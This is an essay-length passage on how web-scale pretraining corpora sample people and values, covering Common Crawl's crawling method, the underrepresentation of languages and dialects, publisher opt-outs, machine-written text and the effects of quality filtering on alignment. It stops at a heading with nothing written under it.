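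Whether models manage this depends on what people leave out. Writers tend to mention an object's colour only when it is unusual, which is an example of reporting bias. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) asked language models for the typical colours of objects. Smaller models had amplified the bias in earlier studies, but very large ones such as GPT-3 and PaLM could overcome it. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) reviews similar research and concludes that models overcome reporting bias only to some extent.

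More recent evidence from models that handle images is less encouraging. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) looked for information that people omit from captions, such as how many objects there are or which one is on the left. They estimate that only 0.1% of the captions in LAION, a web collection of billions of images, describe where things are in relation to each other. More data, larger models and captions translated from other languages did not produce the skills that depend on this information. Better instructions to the people writing captions did help. For the same pictures, some instructions produced two to three times as much counting and spatial description as others.

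None of these experiments concerns moral conduct. Large models will probably infer everyday decency from what people already write if it resembles the colour of a banana. But if it is more like counting, collecting more of the same text will not supply it, and developers will have to ask people to describe it.

Even a perfect record of people's values would not settle which values AI should follow. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, relies on the philosophical distinction between facts and values. What people do and believe is a fact, but they could be mistaken about what they ought to do, so AI cannot become ethical "just by learning from people's existing choices". Developers would still have to decide whose choices to learn from, and whether to leave out people who are plainly cruel or unreasonable.

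### Those who write little or nothing

A sample of text can only include people who write. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) collects figures on who those people are. OpenAI built the corpus for GPT-2, an early model, from pages that Reddit users had linked to. In a 2016 survey, 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Surveys of Wikipedia's contributors put the share of women and girls between 8.8% and 15%. Harassment also drives people off the large sites, and the smaller sites they move to have fewer links and are less likely to end up in a corpus.

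Bender and colleagues conclude that white supremacist and misogynistic views, among others, are more common in English web corpora than in the population. They infer this from who takes part online and whose text survives collection and filtering, without comparing the two rates directly. The inference is plausible, but it does not give the size of the difference.

Weighting can partly correct for a group's underrepresentation in a corpus. If women write 15% of a site's text, a curator can raise their share to half by weighting their text 5.7 times as heavily as men's. But the women who write for the site may differ from the women who don't, and heavier weights only make the corpus depend more on those who do.

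Gabriel, drawing on the economist Amartya Sen, notes that people with few opportunities often adapt by wanting less. Even a corpus that faithfully records a disadvantaged group's wishes in the group's own words could therefore understate what its members deserve.

Animals and future people write nothing, so no weighting of authors can include them. The corpus contains only what past and present humans wrote about them, and reporting bias affects that too. Gordon and Van Durme observe that reports of forest fires in California mention the homes destroyed and the people killed, but seldom the number of deer or chipmunks. Gabriel asks whether the interests of animals and of people not yet born should count in alignment. People today care about their descendants, which would give future generations some indirect representation, but Gabriel expects that concern to weaken for more distant generations.

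### Five candidate populations

Corpus linguists disagree about whether to sample the language people produce or the language they receive. For alignment there are at least three more candidates, and a hypothetical town of 1,000 people shows how much the choice matters. Ten residents think it is fine to kick stray dogs, and each posts about it 50 times. Another 475 post 20 times each to condemn it, and the other 515 disapprove but never post.

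The town has produced 10,000 posts about kicking dogs, and 5% of them endorse it. Suppose each of these cruel posts draws 100 readers because it is shocking, while each of the others draws 25. The cruel posts then make up about 17% of what people read, but only 1% of the townspeople endorse kicking dogs. A faithful model might endorse it 5%, 17% or 1% of the time, depending on whether it represents what was written, what was read or what the townspeople believe.

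| Population | What it gets right | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Texts produced | Covers language as people write it, including the ugly parts that a model may need to recognise | Counts prolific writers many times over and silent people not at all |
| Texts read | Allows for the influence that some texts have | Gives a few publishers most of the weight and rewards whatever attracts attention |
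| People, counted equally | Stops anyone from gaining weight by posting more | Keeps the prejudices of the majority, and requires asking people who have written nothing |
| Considered moral judgements | Aims at what people endorse after reflection | Very little such text exists, and someone has to choose whose reflection counts |
| Situations an assistant will meet | Fits the use that people will make of the model | Supplies the questions but not the right answers |

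Considered judgements come closest to the working definition of alignment as conduct that accords with values people would endorse. Gabriel discusses a version in which AI follows the preferences people would have if they were rational and well informed. This would avoid many errors that come from ignorance or poor reasoning. But nobody can observe such preferences directly, so developers would have to correct the ones they do observe, and the result would no longer be a plain sample. A well-informed person can also be malicious.

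One way to collect considered judgements is to start from a tradition that has already worked them out. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) describes how experts built a set of Arabic and English training examples based on Islamic ethics, theology and law. They looked for suitable prompts, wrote and checked the answers, and paired better responses with worse ones. The source of the values is explicit, which is an advantage over a web corpus. However, these examples are for post-training, and experts could not write enough text by hand to pretrain a model. People outside the tradition might also reject some of its judgements.

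A population of situations has a different weakness, because the most common situations are rarely the ones that matter most. Rogers (2021), in *Changing the World by Changing the Data*, notes that most of the questions people ask in daily life are about things like the time and the weather, so a natural sample would help little in building a question-answering system. Gabriel similarly points out that emergencies can be morally important but are so rare that there is little behaviour to learn from. Developers would have to sample them separately, much as corpus compilers do with a rare register.

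The choice becomes easier when developers separate what a model should know about from how it should act. A broad sample of the texts people produce suits the first purpose, since a model has to recognise cruelty and understand the people who defend it. Considered judgements about the situations an assistant will meet suit the second. This distinction follows the later view of Biber and colleagues that a corpus is representative for a particular purpose. But pretraining applies the same penalty to every token, whatever its purpose, so the model learns to imitate both kinds of material unless something in the text or in later training distinguishes them.

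### The case for choosing deliberately

Even if no population is right for everything, Rogers argues that developers cannot avoid a choice by taking the web as it comes. Whoever collects the most convenient text has also chosen whose language and view of the world the model will learn. A reviewer of the paper objected that modern training sets are so large that they are no longer samples but "the entire data universe". Rogers answers that most human speech and writing is not in them, for legal, ethical and practical reasons, and should stay out.

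Deliberate choice also has a technical justification, because most features of language are rare and rare features are hard to learn from text in its natural proportions. Rogers cites an experiment in which RoBERTa, an early model, learned irregular English verbs from fewer than 10 million tokens, but after 30 billion still struggled with some of the rules that make certain complicated questions ungrammatical. A moral distinction that seldom comes up in writing could be just as hard to learn, although the experiment tested only grammar and much larger models have been built since.

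Bender and colleagues want curators to choose what to include in a corpus, rather than collect everything and then try to remove what looks dangerous. They would collect only as much text as the project can afford to document. They also warn of "value-lock", in which a model trained on a fixed corpus keeps older attitudes after social movements have changed what people find acceptable, and retraining it is expensive. This also limits fidelity, because even a perfect sample of language use represents a society as it was before training began.

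*From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) argues that pretraining commits a model to no particular values and produces a jumble of perspectives, which post-training may come too late to fix. It recommends designing the data around chosen values from the start of pretraining. *Positive Alignment* (2026) recommends that developers look for text that shows people living well, and that they upsample cross-cultural knowledge and writing that helps others.

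Goldberg (2021), in *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots*, gives the opposing case. Goldberg agrees with most of what Bender and colleagues wrote but thinks they treat one political view of good language as if it were the only option. Goldberg considers a model that reflects how people really use language at least as valid. Slurs are part of language, and a model trained without them would let very toxic text through if used as a filter. Novelists and rappers use offensive words for good reasons. Where such words are out of place, Goldberg would rather deal with them in the application than in the underlying model.

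The filter example is a good argument against deleting all offensive text. It is a weaker argument against adding better text, changing the proportions, or labelling offensive text, because these all keep the slurs in the data, where the model can learn to recognise them. Rogers accepts that researchers studying the views of Reddit users need an unaltered sample of their writing. But most developers are building systems to perform tasks, and they may well want a system that is less racist than its data. Goldberg's position also doesn't support using raw web text, because raw web text is not a faithful sample of language use.

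*VAL-Bench* (2025) argues that it is impractical to clean a corpus of up to 36 trillion tokens so that it expresses one consistent set of values. Size alone does not seem to be the obstacle, since Reflection filtered even more web text for Beam. The harder part is deciding what to filter for. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) outlines a method for continued pretraining when less demanding remedies have failed. It places each document in a space of basic human values, keeps those close to a target profile, and downsamples those that reinforce the unwanted orientation. The calculation is simple, but someone must first choose the target profile.

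### Who gets to decide

At present, an employee of an AI company would usually decide which language to avoid. Goldberg calls the question of who decides "a huge political issue", and considers the values in the paper by Bender and colleagues distinctly North American and left-leaning. Rogers agrees that it would be wrong to impose one set of values on everybody, and adds that even social categories differ from place to place. People discriminate by skin tone in both India and the United States, but Americans treat it as a sign of race, while Indians connect it with caste, class and ethnic group.

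Rogers argues that developers should document what they put in a corpus and whom it represents, so that users can judge it and communities can press for changes. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), which describes a method that could instil bad values as easily as good ones, also calls for disclosure and for involving many stakeholders in the choice. Documentation is useful, but it is a modest safeguard. Islam and Zaman found that few developers disclose even the subject domains of their training text, and a user who learns that a corpus is biased has still had no say in what went into it.

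Gabriel looks for fair procedures that would give people a say in choosing principles. Even someone who had discovered the true morality could not prove it to everyone else, so building it into a powerful technology would mean imposing it on people who reasonably disagree. Gabriel considers three procedures, and each has consequences for corpora, although none was designed with them in mind.

One approach is to rely on what people from different cultures already agree on, and human rights are the most promising candidate. A curator could use them to identify text that endorses violence against a group, but they would be little help with a case like a cashier giving too much change. Agreement can also be superficial. Gabriel cites a survey of 84 documents on AI ethics that found convergence on principles such as fairness and privacy, but wide differences over what the principles mean. The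 sample was itself unrepresentative, since companies had written the largest share of the documents, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America had little representation.

Gabriel's next procedure is a thought experiment from the philosopher John Rawls, in which people choose principles without knowing who they will be or what they will believe. Gabriel thinks they would want AI to be safe, would probably want humans to keep some control over it, and might insist that it benefit the worst-off. The experiment counts against treating the texts produced as the population when a corpus is meant to represent values. Someone who might turn out to be one of the 515 townspeople who never post would have no reason to give all the weight to those who do.

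The remaining procedure is to add up people's views by voting or some other rule. Here Gabriel points to well-known mathematical difficulties, the oldest of which is due to the Marquis de Condorcet. Suppose three equally large groups vote on whether a corpus should represent texts produced, texts read, or people counted equally. They rank the options as follows:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
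|---|---|---|---|
| A | Texts produced | Texts read | People |
| B | Texts read | People | Texts produced |
| C | People | Texts produced | Texts read |

Two of the three groups prefer texts produced to texts read, two prefer texts read to people, and two prefer people to texts produced. Whichever option wins, a majority prefers one of the others. Real votes need not come out this way, and discussion may change people's rankings, but a vote does not guarantee a corpus that most people prefer to each alternative.

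### Representing a spread of views

These procedures are all meant to find principles that everyone can live under. An alternative is to build a model that can represent many views. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways to do this. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. An Overton pluralistic model, named after the political term for the range of acceptable opinion, presents all the reasonable answers together. A steerably pluralistic model answers from a particular perspective when asked.

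Distributional pluralism is the closest to fidelity. Sorensen and colleagues suggest pretraining on more text from the target population as one way to achieve it, because the training loss pushes a model towards the distribution in its corpus. They recommend it for tasks such as simulating a population or trying out a survey. But they note that a general assistant built this way would repeat harmful opinions as often as people hold them, and that for many open-ended questions nobody knows how common each answer is. It is also unclear which population a product like ChatGPT should match. The same paper reports early evidence that post-training makes models match populations less well, so a carefully proportioned corpus might not have the intended effect on the finished assistant.

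Overton pluralism offers a different way to handle the 5% of texts that endorse cruelty. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if suggestive evidence supports it or a significant part of the population would agree with it, and allow additional restrictions for safety. A developer could use such a restriction to rule out cruelty, however popular it was. A harmless view that 5% of people hold could still appear in every answer, instead of in one answer out of twenty.

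The corpus then needs enough good text on each reasonable view for the model to explain it well, and the exact share of each view matters less. Biber similarly preferred covering the full range of a language to matching its proportions. Steerable pluralism has a similar requirement, but the text must also make clear whose perspective it expresses. Much of the practical work so far happens in post-training. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), for example, trains a single small model to give several perspectives in one response. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) mentions the argument that ordinary assistants already do some of this, because their longer answers usually include a few different views.

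Presenting every reasonable view can create false balance. If an answer puts the opinion of 5% of people next to that of 95% without comment, readers may assume that the two have equal support. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that answers could include how much support or certainty each view has. Doing this reliably would require information about the real proportions, even if the model's developers had deliberately chosen different ones for the corpus.

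## What web-scale corpora actually sample

A developer who wanted to know how much support each view has would naturally look in the pretraining corpus. Most such corpora start with Common Crawl, the public web archive that supplied Olmo 3 and part of Beam. The nonprofit that runs the archive estimates that it supplies 70–90% of the training tokens for nearly all large language models, but it gave that figure in a submission to a British consultation on copyright, where it had reason to stress its importance. Baack (2024) notes in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have their own crawlers. But for most developers who publish their sources, Common Crawl is the sampling frame, as two libraries in Providence were for much of the Brown corpus.

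### How Common Crawl chooses pages

A crawler is a program that fetches web pages and follows their links to find more. In 2023 Common Crawl's director and its main crawl engineer told Baack how theirs works. They keep a database of known addresses, which then held 25 billion, and each month the crawler fetches up to about three billion of them. It gives priority to websites with high harmonic centrality, a score for how closely the rest of the web links to a site. Common Crawl gives the formula as

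$$H(v) = \sum_{u \neq v} \frac{1}{d(u,v)}$$

where *d*(*u*, *v*) is the number of links on the shortest path from site *u* to site *v*. A site that links directly to *v* adds 1 to its score, a site two links away adds a half, and a site with no path to *v* adds nothing.

Suppose 50 sites about life in one valley link only to each other, so each scores 49. If a portal that a million other sites link to then adds a link to one of them, that site's score rises by 500,001, and the other 49 gain about 333,000 each. Their scores had been low because the sites were isolated. The score doesn't measure how many people read the sites or how well they record life in the valley.

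A site with a higher score is more likely to enter the crawl, and the crawler fetches more of its pages. Addresses that are new or haven't been visited for a while also move up the list. The minimum score depends on the monthly quota. The director thought a crawl ten times as large would mostly add junk.

Common Crawl's documentation still describes this method, along with an older measure called PageRank. In July 2026, Common Crawl (2026) added that its crawler returns less and less often to pages that rarely change. A finished diary is therefore less likely to be in a given month's crawl than a shop page with new prices every day. Developers who combine many snapshots, as the Olmo team did, can recover some of the missed pages.

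In a random sample of the web, every page would have a known chance of selection. In a web crawl, that chance depends on links and is zero for any page the crawler has never discovered. Nobody knows how many such pages exist, and the director called the web "practically infinite".

Paris, Paris and Baumann (2026), in *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage from Longitudinal Set Intersections*, measured coverage for a much smaller target, the websites of about 150 German universities. They assumed that each crawl captures a random fraction *c* of the pages and that a fraction *α* of pages survives each year. The share of one crawl's pages that turn up in another crawl *t* years later is then

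$$g(t) = c\,\alpha^{t}$$

Fifteen crawls between 2013 and 2021 gave *c* = 0.46 and *α* = 0.73, so even a crawler aimed at a few universities missed more than half of the pages it could have fetched, and 27% of the addresses turned over each year. The coverage estimate may well be too high, because a crawler that keeps returning to the same pages produces more overlap than random sampling would.

Common Crawl's engineers have since found that one random fraction does not describe their own archive. In Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026), in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, the web consists of a well-linked core that every crawl captures and a changeable remainder that each crawl captures only in part. If the core is a fraction *κ* of the web and a crawl captures a fraction *c* of the remainder, the core's share of the crawl is

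$$\mu = \frac{\kappa}{\kappa + (1-\kappa)\,c}$$

If, for illustration, the core is 10% of all pages and the crawler captures all of it but only 20% of the rest, the core makes up 36% of the crawl. Filtering the crawl cannot recover pages that the crawler never fetched.

But Common Crawl also warns that highly ranked domains tend to be underrepresented. Its crawler obeys sites that restrict it and avoids overloading their servers, so a famous site can appear in every crawl while contributing only a small part of its pages. Baack points out, for example, that Common Crawl contains some Wikipedia articles but not the full site. The archive gives well-linked sites more weight than if every website counted equally, but it probably underrepresents the most popular ones relative to their readership.

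Fuller coverage may not help. A contributor to the mailing-list thread *Which percentage of the web is contained in common crawl?* asks whether it matters if the crawl misses an unpopular video or the page for an out-of-stock product. This is Biber's problem of importance again, except that Common Crawl has an exact measure of importance, which is based on links.

The crawl engineer told Baack that the archive was "reasonably representative", though the staff were unsure in what way. In *Q2 2026 Update*, Skrenta (2026), Common Crawl's executive director, writes that the data should represent the open web, including its languages, communities and cultures. The open web is a specific enough population to aim for, but it is a poor substitute for everything people say and write.

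### Pages that people share

Some developers have used recommendations instead of links to choose pages. OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's corpus, contains web pages that Reddit users had upvoted at least three times. In *Know thy corpus! Robust methods for digital curation of Web corpora*, Sharoff (2020) compared it with Wikipedia and ukWac, a 2005 crawl of British websites. Sharoff sorted each corpus into 100 topics, using software that groups words that tend to occur together.

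The largest topic in OpenWebText was police, courts and crime, at 8.6%. American news and politics were also unusually prominent, and "Trump" was nearly as frequent as "why". The British crawl had more about education, public services and things for sale, and Wikipedia had more about species, places and the plots of films and novels.

A web crawl collects whatever text is available, whether or not anyone reads it. OpenWebText is limited to pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three upvotes, which are evidence that somebody saw the page and liked it. But this threshold is a crude measure of readership, because a page with three upvotes and a page with 30,000 each enter the corpus once, and only Reddit users could vote.

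The pages available to a crawler are also a biased sample. Sharoff attributes the prominence of education and government in ukWac partly to their websites being easy to crawl and seldom barring robots. The crawl also picked up pages left over from a 2004 contest to top Google's results for the nonsense phrase "nigritude ultramarine". Contestants had filled these pages with the phrase, which made "nigritude" look like an ordinary English word.

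The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the sampling method, because the two corpora also differ in country and period. For example, British text from 2005 wouldn't discuss a Trump presidency, however it was sampled. The higher proportion of news relative to school prospectuses is easier to attribute to Reddit.

### Speech, private writing and most languages

Biber estimates that conversation makes up most of a language, and a web crawl contains almost none of it. Common Crawl collects web pages and very little audio or video, and transcripts of everyday talk are scarce online. Emails and private messages are behind passwords, and Facebook has blocked the crawler for years. The British National Corpus, which includes recorded conversations, comes much closer to everyday language use. People who are offline, or who read the web without posting, appear in the crawl mainly when somebody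 else writes about them.

Most languages are nearly absent as well. W3Techs, which surveys websites, found in mid-August 2026 that 49.5% of sites were in English, 6.0% in Spanish, 5.9% in German, 4.9% in Japanese, 4.5% in French and 4.1% in Portuguese. Counting each site under one language exaggerates English's lead. OBDILCI's *WWW State of Multilingualism* (2026) estimates that 15% of websites are multilingual, with an average of five languages each, so 100 websites have about 160 language versions. English would account for at most 64.5 of these, or 40%, even if all 15 multilingual sites were counted under other languages and also had English versions. This is only a rough correction because the two surveys cover different sets of sites.

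Common Crawl publishes a count of its pages by language. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, an automatically generated report, used the August 2026 figures and found 122 languages with less than 0.1% of pages each. Its total of 1.7 billion native speakers is preliminary, but individual languages are clearly underrepresented. Gujarati has about 65 million native speakers and 0.0127% of the pages. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) puts the whole crawl at 2.14 billion pages, so roughly 270,000 are in Gujarati, or one for every 240 speakers. Amharic has about 35 million native speakers and 0.0046% of the pages.

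The software that produces these counts recognises 160 of the several thousand languages that people speak. Pages in the other languages get the wrong label or none, so the table cannot show how rare those pages are.

Common Crawl acknowledges that its data "has always been biased towards English content". This is partly because the crawler runs in the United States, so multilingual sites tend to show it their English version. Since late 2024 the organisation has asked volunteers for the addresses of web pages in other languages, and Vaughan, one of its engineers, reported more than 4,700 from 67 people. Each address can lead the crawler to many more pages, but only if speakers of the language have put them online.

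### A group's language in other people's hands

A corpus can also underrepresent a dialect of English, and dialects are harder to count because web pages aren't labeled by dialect. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) looked for African American Language in 12 open corpora, most of them drawn largely from Common Crawl. Many, but not all, African Americans use this variety, which has its own grammar. In "He be driving", for instance, "be" marks a habit. They used a classifier that earlier researchers had built from Twitter posts to find documents in which African American Language was the most likely variety.

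| Corpus | Share of documents in African American Language |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | 0.18% |
| RefinedWeb | 0.12% |
| Dolma | 0.12% |
| C4 before removal of pages with blocked words | 0.11% |
| The Pile | 0.08% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| OpenWebText | 0.03% |
| Dolmino | 0.03% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| Olmo-mix | 0.02% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.01% |
| RedPajama | 0.007% |

African American Language made up only 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational pages that Deas and colleagues included for comparison. Filtering accounts for some of the differences between corpora, but the language is also mostly spoken rather than written, so even a perfect sample of web pages would contain less of it than its number of speakers suggests.

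Even these percentages may be too high. Three native speakers with training in linguistics judged 1,054 texts from C4, a corpus that Google made from a single Common Crawl snapshot. They found features of the variety in 44.7% of texts where the classifier was 50–60% confident, but in only 23.0% of texts where it was at least 90% confident. Many of the false matches were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The classifier could also have missed passages in the variety inside longer documents in mainstream English, so the true share could instead be higher.

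The annotators thought a native speaker was unlikely to have written 51% of the texts that did contain features of the dialect. Most of those (70%) did not seem to be written by a human, and others were advertisements in which companies imitated the dialect, such as "Ball out by clicking the link below". People can misjudge authorship, and annotators in an earlier study judged 21% of human-written texts to be unnatural or probably not human, but 51% is well above that.

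The annotators also judged 28.9% of the texts inappropriate for a language model to produce and 24.5% likely to reinforce stereotypes. These two figures are less reliable. Agreement between annotators (where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) was 0.62 on whether the writer was a native speaker, 0.19 on appropriateness and −0.02 on stereotypes. Deas and colleagues take the disagreement as a reason to involve more speakers in such decisions. It also means that three other annotators might have produced quite different percentages.

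Some authentic text is also unrepresentative because of its genre. About 12% of the African American Language documents in C4 share a sequence of eight tokens with hip-hop lyrics, and the real share is probably higher because no collection of lyrics is complete. Lyrics are part of Black culture, but few people talk to a doctor or a chatbot the way lyrics are written.

Weighting can increase the amount of a group's language in a corpus, but it can't make that language more authentic. A curator who repeated these C4 texts ten times would have ten times as much African American Language, and native speakers would still doubt the origin of half of it. This is a problem for the proposal by Grieve and colleagues that balancing dialects also balances values, because an advertisement in borrowed dialect expresses the outlook of the marketers who wrote it.

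More authentic text would help models understand people who speak this dialect, but that wouldn't necessarily mean models should reply in it. Deas and colleagues cite research in which African American users preferred chatbots that replied in mainstream English. They also warn that collecting more text without a community's consent can expose private information.

### Publishers who opt out

Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, a file in which site owners list what crawlers may not fetch. Between April 2023 and April 2024, owners restricted about 5% of all tokens in C4 and two similar corpora, and about 25% of the tokens from the most important domains. They blocked OpenAI's crawlers more often than those of other developers. *The New York Times* and other publishers block Common Crawl. Since 2025, Common Crawl has also published a list of the legal requests it receives to leave material out.

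Recent crawls are smaller. Common Crawl's *October 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2025) reported 2.61 billion pages from 38.5 million domains, and the August 2026 crawl had 2.14 billion from 33.1 million. Opt-outs may have contributed, but crawl size varies from month to month, and Common Crawl gives no reason for the decline in its announcements.

When a site blocks a crawler, the block affects future crawls but doesn't remove the site's pages from earlier snapshots. A corpus built from many snapshots can therefore contain a newspaper's articles from 2021 and none from 2026. Its coverage of current events then depends more on the sites that still allow crawling.

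Common Crawl's documentation mentions a 2025 conference paper in which models trained without opted-out pages learned general knowledge about as well as models trained with them. This suggests that opt-outs do little harm to factual knowledge, since facts usually appear on many sites. But it is little evidence of whose language and judgement remain, because another site can repeat a newspaper's facts without its style or editorial standards.

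Other people, meanwhile, want their sites included. Common Crawl reports that marketers now look up their sites' harmonic centrality, because a higher score means more frequent crawling and a better chance of reaching AI training data. Similarly, bloggers readily gave permission for the Welsh corpus, while private speakers held back. A sampling frame that lets people choose whether to be included will tend to overrepresent those with something to promote.

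### Machine-written text

The web also contains more and more text by language models. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026. It estimates that language models had written or edited text on about 24% of pages in the last snapshot. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

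Detection software makes mistakes, so Visokay and colleagues used snapshots from before 2022, when machine-written text was rare, to estimate how often the software mislabels human writing. They used texts of known origin to estimate how much machine writing it misses. Their corrected estimates for 2019 still range from 0.8% to 4.9%, depending on how central a site is, although hardly any page could have contained machine-written text then. An error of a few points would not change the trend. But the 24% is a share of pages, and a human essay with one paragraph polished by a model counts as much as an entire page written by one. The share of machine-written words could be much lower.

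Machine text is most common on the least connected sites, where it appears on 27.5% of pages, compared with 11.6% on the most central ones. English pages have more of it than pages in other languages, and commercial sites have more than government or university sites.

Grieve and colleagues regard machine-written text as part of the language now, so a faithful corpus of current usage would include it. This makes sense if the population is the public web in 2026, or everything people read, since readers come across machine-written pages as well as human-written ones. It is less convincing if the population is the language people produce, because Grieve and colleagues define a variety partly by the social background of the people who produce it, and a language model has no social background.

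For a corpus that is supposed to show what people value, there is a good case for leaving machine text out. Suppose that 5% of human texts on some question express an unusual view, that AI assistants express it in 1% of theirs, and that assistants write a quarter of all the texts:

$$0.75 \times 5\% + 0.25 \times 1\% = 4\%$$

The view has lost a fifth of its share in the corpus without anyone changing their mind. A developer might welcome this if the view is cruel. But the change comes from how other companies trained their assistants, and the new model's developer had no part in those decisions and may not know what they were.

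Developers sometimes choose to train on machine-generated text. The Olmo team used plenty of it in midtraining, but selected it for a purpose and knew where it came from. Machine-generated text in a web crawl is unlabeled, so it looks like evidence of how people write.

Machine-written text is difficult to remove. One of the detectors that Visokay and colleagues tested caught only 15% of the non-English machine-written text in a multilingual benchmark, so filtering with it would clean the English part of a corpus far better than the rest. A developer could instead favour well-connected sites, where machine text is less common, but the least connected sites include a Swedish rabbit breeder, a dog-walking service in Louisville and a fraternal lodge in Florida. A corpus already short of ordinary people's writing can't easily spare them. Snapshots from before 2022 avoid nearly all of the machine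 text, but they contain nothing people have written since.

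## Who is removed by quality filters

Developers try to keep machine-written text out of a corpus, and they also remove spam, pornography, menus, duplicates and many ordinary pages that a classifier scores too low. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) started with 200 billion documents from Common Crawl and kept about 3 billion for a public corpus called DCLM-Baseline. They acknowledge that this made it "non-representative of the full set of instances". This matters more if some of the removed pages aren't junk, so several teams have checked whose pages the filters remove.

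### From crawl to corpus

In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) describe the standard steps in unusual detail. They built FineWeb, a public corpus of 15 trillion tokens, and tested the main steps by training small models on text processed with and without them.

Developers usually begin by discarding whole websites. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023), whose rules FineWeb and DCLM borrow, describes a blocklist of 4.6 million domains. Next, a small program trained on Wikipedia estimates how likely each remaining page is to be in English. FineWeb keeps pages that score at least 0.65. Google's older C4 corpus used a different program and required 0.99.

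Rules then remove text that doesn't look like prose. C4's makers dropped lines without a final punctuation mark, pages with fewer than five sentences, and pages with a curly bracket, which usually means code. They also dropped any page with a word from a list of "bad" words. When Penedo and colleagues tried the punctuation rule by itself, it removed about 30% of the tokens and raised scores on a common-sense benchmark more than any other single rule.

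Deduplication removes copies and near-copies. The FineWeb team's software turns the five-word sequences on each page into 112 numbers, in 14 groups of 8. If two pages have a similarity of *s*, each number matches with probability *s*. The software treats the pages as duplicates when all eight numbers in at least one group match, which happens with probability

$$1-(1-s^{8})^{14}$$

Two pages that are 75% similar have a 77% chance of counting as duplicates, and two that are 50% similar have a 5% chance. More deduplication isn't always better. When Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates across all 96 snapshots, starting with the newest, the oldest snapshots lost up to 90% of their text. In the old snapshot they examined, the remaining text was worse than the removed text, with more advertisements and lists of keywords. Pages that had lasted for years were removed because they also appeared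 in later snapshots, while short-lived junk stayed. The team settled on deduplicating each snapshot separately.

The last filter is a classifier. A developer picks a reference set of good text, trains the classifier to tell it apart from random web pages, and keeps the pages with the highest scores. For GPT-3, OpenAI's reference set was Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had recommended. Li and colleagues had more success using both OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers that comes partly from OpenAI's models, and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. They trained their classifier on about 400,000 documents, half of them from the reference set, and kept the top 10% of pages.

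FineWeb-Edu consists of 1.3 trillion tokens selected from FineWeb for their educational value. Penedo and colleagues used Meta's Llama 3 model to score 460,000 pages from 0 to 5, then trained a classifier on those scores to rate the rest.

Newer corpora still depend on these methods. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) describes a multilingual corpus that reuses FineWeb-Edu. In 2026, Reflection used a small quality model as the last step in filtering Beam's web text.

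### A filter is a sampling rule

Suppose that text *x* has a share *p*(*x*) of the crawl and passes the filter with probability *w*(*x*). Its share of the filtered corpus is

$$p'(x)=\frac{p(x)\,w(x)}{\sum_{y}p(y)\,w(y)}$$

The same formula works for groups of texts if *w* is the group's average pass rate. Take a group that writes 10% of the text and has a pass rate of 15%, beside a majority with a pass rate of 30%:

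$$\frac{0.10\times0.15}{0.10\times0.15+0.90\times0.30}=\frac{0.015}{0.285}\approx5.3\%$$

The group's share falls by almost half. Only the ratio between the pass rates matters, so rates of 1.5% and 3% would give the same result. A second filter with the same ratio would cut the share to 2.7%.

Strict cut-offs can turn a small difference in scores into a large relative difference in pass rates. Suppose a group writes 10% of the unfiltered text, scores in both the group and the majority follow a bell curve, and the group's average is half a standard deviation lower. A cut-off that passes half of the majority's text passes 31% of the group's, which reduces the group's share of the corpus to 6.4%. A cut-off that passes 10% of the majority's text passes 3.7% of the group's, which reduces its share to 4.0%.

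The compilers of the Brown corpus also gave different kinds of text different chances of selection, but they first listed the kinds and chose how much of each to include. A developer who applies a quality classifier sets pass rates for dialects, professions and countries without listing any of them. Giving more weight to a group's text that passed can restore the group's share of the corpus, but that text is the part of its writing that most resembles the reference set.

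### What a list of bad words removed

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt C4 with and without its word-list filter, which removes any page containing a listed word. The list was compiled to keep a search engine's autocomplete suggestions clean. The filter removed 30 million of 395 million documents (8%) but 21% of the tokens, probably because a longer page is more likely to contain a listed word.

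Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed documents by topic. Largely sexual material made up 31%, and the other topics included medicine, science, law and politics. Mentions of sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than mentions of other identities. In a small sample of removed documents, 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Most of the sample was text the list was meant to catch, but it also included discussions of same-sex marriage.

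The differences between dialects were larger. The list removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. These rates are approximate because they come from the same Twitter-based classifier that native speakers later found unreliable on C4. However, the rate for African American English fits the shares that Deas and colleagues counted in C4. The dialect was already very scarce before the list, at 0.11%, and fell to 0.07% after it. The reweighting formula gives the same drop for a pass rate of 58% against an average of 92%.

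### Whose writing resembles the reference set

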